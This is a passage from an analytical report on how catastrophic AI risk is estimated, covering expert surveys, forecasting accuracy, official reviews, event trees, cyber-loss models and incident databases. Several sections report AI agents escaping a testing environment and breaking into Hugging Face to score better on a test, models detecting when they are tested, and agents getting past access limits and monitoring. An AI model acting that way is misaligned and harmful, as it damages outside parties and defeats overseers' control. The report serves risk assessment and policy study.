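P(at least D deaths) = P(at least 1 million deaths) × (D / 1 million)^(−α).

The exponent α sets how rare the largest disasters are. If α is 1, a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. If the whole 21.5% for dangerous capabilities referred to deaths, the chance of 800 million deaths would be about 0.4% with an exponent of 0.6, 0.03% with 1, and 0.01% with 1.15. Exponents between about 0.6 and 1.15 therefore cover the tournament's whole range.

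Those values are plausible, since Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of conflict, has estimated exponents of about 0.5 for deaths in wars between states and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. An expert could therefore believe that dangerous AI capabilities have both a 21.5% chance of killing a million people by 2030 and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million.

The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the Delphi scale counted financial losses and intangible harm as well as deaths. If only a third of the 21.5% concerned deaths, exponents between about 0.45 and 1 would be enough to match the tournament. Nobody knows the real share, because experts gave one answer for all ten areas of harm.

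The Delphi figures are also averages, while the tournament's are medians, which a few very high answers barely move. The tournament covered AI as a whole and ended a month before ChatGPT came out, whereas each Delphi figure covers one risk. Records of past wars can't show what the power law would be for AI. The calculation shows only that the two results could be consistent, not that either is right.

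### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked many more people about extinction. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. The 2023 survey was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

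The survey also happened to test consistency by giving different researchers different versions of the question. About 1,300 were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and their median estimate was 5%. About 660 were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second scenario can't be more likely, because it is included in the first. The groups were not small, but people tend to choose round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion could have moved the median from 5% to 10%. Describing a particular way for things to go wrong may also have made it easier to imagine.

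People tend to overlook these distinctions in public debate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In the 2023 edition of the survey, 10% was the median only for the version of the question about losing control. Even that version included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

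In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and did not ask for probabilities. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and used 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 who answered this question, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

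This is consistent with the AI Impacts result. A researcher may think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% worried about alignment and control, and 1% about human disempowerment, concerns that many people would consider closely related to existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the survey, says that the figure "doesn’t tell the full story" for this reason. Still, at most about 8% gave any of these answers, so existential risk was not most researchers' chief concern in 2024.

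Another result from the UCL survey, harder to reconcile with widespread fear of catastrophe, is that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. A person can think the benefits are at least as great and still see a small chance of extinction, but not if they give extinction much more weight than every ordinary benefit.

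Most of the people invited to the two surveys didn't take part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and roughly 14% took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes people who started and didn't finish, and the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of those they emailed. People who take part in a survey about AI's future or its risks may differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear an existential threat. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern.

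O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for a probability treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that critics have misunderstood its methods and underestimated how robust they are, partly because its 2022 write-up was too brief. Better recruitment can address some complaints about who took part, but not the doubt about whether machine-learning researchers know the chance of human extinction.

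### Smaller polls in the news

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. The source was probably a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, ran from 1 to 9 October. Nearly 40% of respondents wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, together just over half. Cybernews released the results itself, apparently without a scientific paper.

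Even if Cybernews had chosen these 103 people at random, chance could move the result by about ten percentage points either way, so the true figure for researchers like these could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%.

Another of the poll's results is easy to report without its condition. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* begins by saying that nearly two thirds of the researchers found a major threat to humanity within five years plausible. But according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the question was about an AI system capable of improving itself, and 30.4% called the threat very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. A researcher who thought such a system was decades away could still have agreed that it would be dangerous. In a separate question, a little over 40% gave an AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance this century.

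The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number. Most surveys require a number, so people who hold this third view either guess or drop out, and readers can't tell from the median how many did either.

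### How much the wording matters

Karger's team also ran an experiment on members of the public alongside the tournament. One group gave the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 2%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then estimated the same chance in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

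Experts are more used to probabilities and would probably shift less. But the Delphi experts also worked in percentages, and someone dividing 100 points among five boxes is unlikely to write 0.01 in the last one. Avoiding such small numbers would raise the averages most for risks that nearly everyone thinks are remote. This may help explain why the experts still gave even exposure to toxic content and loss of privacy at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after precautions.

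Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have similar problems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that by 2116 machines would be able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions are close to identical, but the researchers' answers were 69 years apart.

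The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, causes even more confusion. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already existed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most of the security practitioners surveyed expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported that survey.

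The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, got much later dates from its expert panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But the panel's definition required AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasts also concern AI's abilities, not the harm it might do. Expecting AGI in 2050 is a reason to doubt a takeover by 2030, but little reason to doubt an attack using existing AI.

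The time limit can matter just as much. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for about two months. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the figures were about 40% and 30%. The two groups disagreed much more about how soon things could go wrong than about whether they eventually might.

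The Delphi study found a similar contrast within the same group of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth in the severity ratings. The experts may worry about something common and moderately harmful that has little chance of killing a million people, or they may worry more about risks outside their own field, which they did not rate for severity.

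### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet say who was right about catastrophe by 2100, but some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 of the 172 questions, all with answers known by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the specialists did about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the 38 questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks.

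Superforecasters did worse than specialists at predicting AI progress, which weakens the best argument for preferring their low estimates of catastrophe, that they are better at forecasting. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by then, and the specialists about 9%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

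Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. Most experts in the institute's study of biological risk expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but it may already have done so when they answered. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

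A person who underestimated AI's abilities might also have underestimated its dangers, but that doesn't mean everyone should raise their estimates by the same factor. Someone who correctly expected rapid progress might also have expected it to improve defences. Four or five questions about AI tests are also a small sample, and their answers are related because one advance in training can raise several scores at once.

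A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy about rare events. A forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and still rank among the best, because the usual measure of accuracy barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. That measure is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the forecaster's score on average. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much.

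Detecting that exaggeration would take many questions. The event would have to fail to happen in about 330 independent questions before the results favoured a forecaster who says 0.1% over one who says 1% by odds of 20 to 1. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, we can observe only one outcome. Even the Delphi figure is almost untestable so far. A 21.5% risk spread evenly over five years is about 4.7% a year, so we should expect an uneventful first year even if the experts are right.

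### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs one of three kinds of support. The first is past cases, such as the accidents an insurer counts among similar drivers, and the second is a theory, such as the known laws an astronomer uses to calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the person has been right about similar questions, and nobody has such a record for extinction. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could accept, and that a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason.

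Forecasters can answer that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. A minister deciding whether to fund AI safety or ban large models makes that judgement, at least implicitly. Stating a probability lets others see the judgement and challenge it. Someone who calls the risk "real" and someone who calls it "remote" might both mean 2%, and Karger argues that a shared set of figures at least helps people in a policy debate find out where they disagree.

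This is a good defence of collecting forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to act on. Saeri and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they cite American guidelines for dams and say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from records of past failures and tests of soil and concrete, while the 10% is an average of opinions that nobody has checked against events. A regulator who applied the same limit to both would be treating very different kinds of evidence as equal.

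How much the unreliability of these forecasts matters depends on the cost of the measure a government is considering. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030. It would save an average of 1.4 million lives at the tournament's highest estimate of the risk, 0.35%, and 40,000 at its lowest, 0.01%. At a price of $10 billion, that is about $7,000 per life saved at the high estimate and $250,000 at the low one. American regulators commonly accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved, so the measure would be worth it either way. If it cost $1 trillion, the cost per life would be about $700,000 or $25 million, and the decision would depend on which forecasters one believed.

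Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the calculation assumes a known benefit, when nobody has shown that any particular measure would halve the risk. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile if one multiplies enough deaths by a made-up probability. Their argument is therefore strongest against expensive or coercive measures justified mainly by a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. It is much weaker against measures such as incident reporting or better screening of DNA orders, which would be useful even if there were no chance of an AI catastrophe.

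Forecasts would also be more useful if people could check them within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute partly did this in its biological study by asking how much particular abilities and safeguards would change the risk. Forecasters could also estimate how many novices with AI would complete a harmless laboratory project in a repeat of the Cambridge trial, or how many serious unauthorised acts large developers would report per million agent tasks. Accurate answers would show which forecasters understood the steps that might lead to extinction, though they wouldn't prove that the same people were right about extinction itself.

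## How official reports and risk models assess the whole

Governments usually want more than an average of people's guesses before they act, so they ask panels of scientists to review the evidence. Engineers and insurers instead break a disaster that has never happened into steps and estimate each step separately.

### Four reviews of worldwide scope

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. On 1 July, the UN published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, by 40 scientists from every region. RAND, an American research organisation, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 for the US Department of Homeland Security. The World Economic Forum's staff built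 its *Global Risks Report 2026* around a survey of more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and civil society.

None of the four gives a probability of a global catastrophe from AI.

| Review | Main evidence | Conclusion about catastrophe | What it can't assess or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Published research and companies' own tests | Severe harm is possible, and experts disagree widely about loss of control | How far test results predict real-world harm |
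| United Nations panel | Published research, AI test scores and incident records | Catastrophic outcomes are possible because safeguards lag behind abilities | The true extent of the biological danger, and all military uses |
| RAND | Published research on six hazards | The risk from AI is rising, and AI can worsen other hazards | How likely an AI catastrophe is |
| World Economic Forum | Opinion survey | AI ranks fifth of 33 risks over ten years | Likelihood, and how bad the worst case would be |

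Several months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio's group reported that the AI systems of late 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were improving at some of the relevant skills, such as working without supervision. The group also narrowed this second edition of its report to what it called emerging risks. It dropped the 2025 edition's separate section on market concentration and single points of failure, so the second edition is less useful for judging whether shared systems could fail together.

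The UN panel reports numbers where it finds models to support them. It cites forecasts of AI's economic effect that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. Economists can start from records of past growth, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, and it varies even among them. The panel contrasts the relative job losses among young Americans with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment.

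The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel's assessment leaves out AI in nuclear command, one of the more direct ways AI could contribute to hundreds of millions of deaths.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face attack. It does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel co-chair Bengio named three conditions that had coincided that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control as when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents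 for several days in July. OpenAI did not lose control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain it.

RAND's assessment, which Congress called for in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the wide use of AI agents. Henry Willis and his colleagues compared AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes were steady or falling, while the other four were likely to rise over the next decade. They also treated AI as something that could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, which is easy to miss when reviewing AI alone.

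Another RAND team followed this up in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer and two colleagues looked for ways AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They found no scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule extinction out. By their account, an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, win people's help or deceive them, and keep running without human maintenance. Governments can watch for progress towards these conditions even if nobody knows how likely they are.

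The World Economic Forum's ranking is the least informative about catastrophe. Its respondents placed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th in severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, so they expected the harm to grow. They did not rate how likely each risk was, and the category could include anything from a biased hiring tool to human extinction.

The two scientific reviews are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the difficulty of acting without evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Political pressure may also affect what such bodies write. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who has represented 134 developing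 countries in UN talks on AI, argues that scientists need freedom from governments while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. A report that needs broad agreement among 40 people may leave out whatever they can't agree on, likely including the probability of catastrophe.

### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations panel says policymakers face an evidence dilemma. They can make major decisions about AI now, without enough scientific evidence, or wait for more evidence and find that it is too late to intervene. The International AI Safety Report describes the same choice and adds that acting too early may lock in measures that don't work.

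The panel's timetable shows how assessments can lag behind AI. The panel published its report ten days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its brief on the attack appeared ten weeks after the break-in. Its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027. AI's abilities can change a lot between annual reports. The panel reports that the best score on one test, in which agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Lawmaking is even slower. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to agents that can do tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when lawmakers began.

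António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" when the panel's report came out, according to UN News (2026). The best argument for his position is that the clearest evidence of some risks, such as AI helping someone start a pandemic, would be the disaster itself. Some decisions, such as releasing an open-weight model, also cannot be reversed. Waiting may not produce good evidence either, because companies choose much of what outsiders see and some models can detect when they are being tested. Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They recommended rules that would produce more evidence, such as requirements to document and report what AI systems do.

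But early rules may target the wrong thing. California's SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since made models more capable partly by giving them more computing power while they answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. A mistaken rule also causes deaths if it delays a useful medical tool. Governments that act before the evidence is in have to guess about the remedy as well as the danger, because they know little about which rules work. The UN panel counted over 40 types of governance instruments for AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

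Some critics think the dilemma matters less than the panel suggests. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote the September brief's admission about human marginalisation or extinction that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". They reply that governments don't need an estimate to act, because a company whose agents break into someone else's computers has done something wrong, and its liability is reason enough.

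This is a good argument about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it is weaker for catastrophes because liability works by making companies pay. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. The panel raises this problem in the passage that Tucker and colleagues criticise, and adds that courts may struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

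A government needs much less evidence to require incident reports than to ban a class of models, because reporting is less of a burden. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres proposed several measures that would impose fairly little burden, including comparable risk assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

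### Event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment uses event trees and fault trees to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and how much harm it will do. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where the outcome could differ, such as when an alarm either works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that events will follow it. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

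Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 serious attempts a year to do something forbidden. Limits on their access fail to stop 10% of these, monitoring misses 20% of the attempts that get through, and the target's defences then fail half the time. The company should expect ten successful attacks a year (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50). But if the access limits and the monitoring both rely on the same AI model, an attempt that gets past one will often get past the other. If monitoring missed 80% of the attempts that got through, there would be 40 successful attacks a year. The miss rate used for monitoring must therefore be its rate after the access limits have failed, which is harder to measure than its rate in general.

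Nuclear engineers have used such methods since the 1970s. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979, regulators withdrew their support for its summary after reviewers found, among other faults, that the study had understated its uncertainty. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted two months later, when American plants had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. One accident doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the study was more useful for identifying small coolant leaks as a major danger at a time when designers worried mostly about large pipe breaks. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island caused such a small leak.

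Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues adapted the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors first go through the features of an AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace paths forwards from each feature to the harm it could cause in society, and backwards from serious harms to the features that could cause them. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool then combines the results into a report card.

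The main difficulty is that AI has little of the data that makes the method work for reactors. A reactor has a fixed design and thousands of parts, such as pumps, whose failures engineers have counted for decades. An AI model may change every few weeks, and it behaves differently in different products. Many of the probabilities in an AI assessment are therefore still expert opinion. Even so, the method has an advantage over a survey. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, a survey shows only that they disagree, while an event tree might show that they disagree about one branch, which somebody could then test.

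### What five steps do to an uncertain uplift

Small uncertainties grow quickly when an estimate has many steps. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each step of a generic five-step plan by *u*, it multiplies the chance that all five steps succeed by *u*⁵. The last column below assumes that each step succeeds 30% of the time without AI.

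| Uplift at each step | Uplift for the whole plan | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.24% |
| 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 1.3% |
| 2.62 | 123 | 30% |

The same trial is thus compatible with AI making the plan about five times less likely to succeed, or 123 times more likely.

The calculation assumes that AI helps equally at every step. It might not help at all with some, such as obtaining materials. If it helped with only four steps, the central estimate would fall from 5.4 to 3.8.

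The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one doesn't change the chances at the next. But people who get through the first step are probably more skilled than those who fail, and may need less help later, in which case the calculation would overstate AI's effect. It could also understate the effect, for example if an AI system caught early mistakes that would otherwise have ruined a later step.

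The third assumption is that a step's chance of success has no upper limit. But a step that already works half the time can't become 2.62 times as likely to work, because its chance of success would then be 131%. AI could at most double each step's chance, which would make the whole plan 32 times as likely to succeed. If each step already worked 80% of the time, AI could make the plan at most about three times as likely to succeed. Very large multipliers are therefore possible only for people who had almost no chance without AI.

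The width of the range depends on how researchers measure the uplift. If they use one estimate for all five steps, any error in it affects every step in the same direction. If they measured each step separately with the same precision, and their errors were unrelated, some errors would cancel out and the interval for the whole plan would run from about 1.3 to 22. Five separate trials would be expensive, but a government would learn far more from them than from applying a single estimate to every step.

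### Cyberattacks and insurers' losses

Hacking is easier to model than biological attacks because it happens every day. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers from SaferAI, a French non-profit, and elsewhere built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The expected annual loss is roughly the product of these four numbers:

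expected loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If AI raised each of the four factors by 30%, the expected loss would nearly triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). A company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

The researchers linked these numbers to AI systems' scores on two hacking tests, and ran the calculation many times with different plausible values to get a range of results. They found that AI generally made attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets. The weakest part is the link between test scores and real attacks, which rests on the judgement of experts and of language models simulating experts. Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so adding more simulated experts may make an estimate look more certain than it is. The link will also stop being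 useful once models get nearly everything right on the tests, which the United Nations panel says is happening with more and more AI tests.

Insurers face the same problem because they need to know how much they might have to pay out at once. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. They can use past claims to estimate losses from fires and car crashes, but for disasters without a history they write scenarios and estimate the losses in each.

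In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payments system. They estimated that the world economy would lose between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years across three versions of the attack, with an average of $3.5 trillion. The worst version exceeds the $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought would clearly count as a global catastrophe. But it is only about 3% of what the world would produce in five years, which would mean a severe recession rather than the end of civilisation. The scenario doesn't depend on AI, although AI could make such an attack easier.

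Scenarios like this help an insurer judge whether it could survive an event, but they are weaker evidence about how likely the event is. The losses are also uncertain, even after an event has happened. For the Amazon outage of October 2025, the highest estimate of insured losses was 15 times the lowest.

Insurers also have little reason to study the very worst outcomes, because their policies cap what they pay and usually exclude war. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers evidently take common-cause failure seriously, but that doesn't show it is likely, since they may refuse to cover a risk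 simply because they can't price it.

### What the models leave out

Slow harms are hard to fit into an event tree because they have no first failure to start from. An analyst could still include their effect on later branches. If hospital staff had a 10% chance of failing to cope without AI in 2026 and a 60% chance in 2036, an outage in 2036 would be six times as likely to become an emergency as the same outage in 2026. Analysts would miss this change if they didn't update their assessment. Few assessments include the political harms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which don't end in an outage.

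Analysts can include only the pathways they have thought of. If their estimates for these are accurate, the total is a minimum for the overall risk, and nobody knows how much to add for the pathways they missed. In June 2026, few people would have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to do better on a test. A broader branch, such as "agents attack an outside company for any reason", would have covered this attack, but analysts would have had almost no data to estimate its probability. More detailed branches are easier to study but leave out more possibilities.

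Risk models can also go wrong by ignoring links between risks. Suppose that a serious cyberattack and a financial crisis each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.04%. If the cyberattack makes the crisis ten times as likely, the chance of both is 0.4%. Separate models could estimate each risk accurately, but combining their results as if the risks were independent would underestimate the chance of both tenfold. The World Economic Forum asks survey respondents which risks could trigger which others and maps their answers. The map is useful for finding links that a model should include, but the respondents' opinions can't show whether one risk makes another twice or ten times as likely.

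### Incident databases

Better models would need records of how often AI systems fail and what happens next. The United Nations panel points to databases maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A third, the AI Incident Database, collects reports that people submit and editors check. MIT's tracker takes its incidents from that database and uses a language model to classify them, so adding their totals would count the same events twice.

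The OECD's monitor finds incidents in the news. Its entries include AI-written summaries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. Its entries on the Hugging Face attack show why counting entries is not a reliable way to count incidents. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), appeared on 21 July and classified the attack as disruption of critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later and added four other platforms. In August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined events involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a way that could lead a reader to think all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

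The monitor also lists events that have not directly harmed anyone. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a company reorganisation. That may well be worth recording as a warning sign, but a model that counted every entry as an accident would be wrong.

News reports are an uneven sample of what goes wrong. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company than a local welfare office, and a dramatic break-in than a thousand slightly bad loan decisions. The database may miss harms in countries with fewer reporters or in languages it doesn't search well. Coverage also changes over time. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI after July 2026, recorded incidents could double even if AI had become no more dangerous.

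Analysts can partly correct for missing cases by estimating the total from the overlap between two databases, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, the second contains 40% of the first's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there are about 200 in total. But the method works only if the databases collect incidents independently. If both rely on the news, they will include the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Both will also miss any incident that nobody noticed.

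Reports from companies would fill some of these gaps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. In its July report, the panel adds that developers of high-risk AI systems sold in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. Such rules cover harm that has already happened, but a probabilistic assessment also needs data on failures that safeguards caught in time. Pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and they usually avoid a penalty if they broke a rule by accident. A similar system for AI could record each time monitoring stopped an agent that had got past its access limits. If analysts also knew how many tasks the agents had attempted, they could replace at least two of the guesses in an event tree with measurements.
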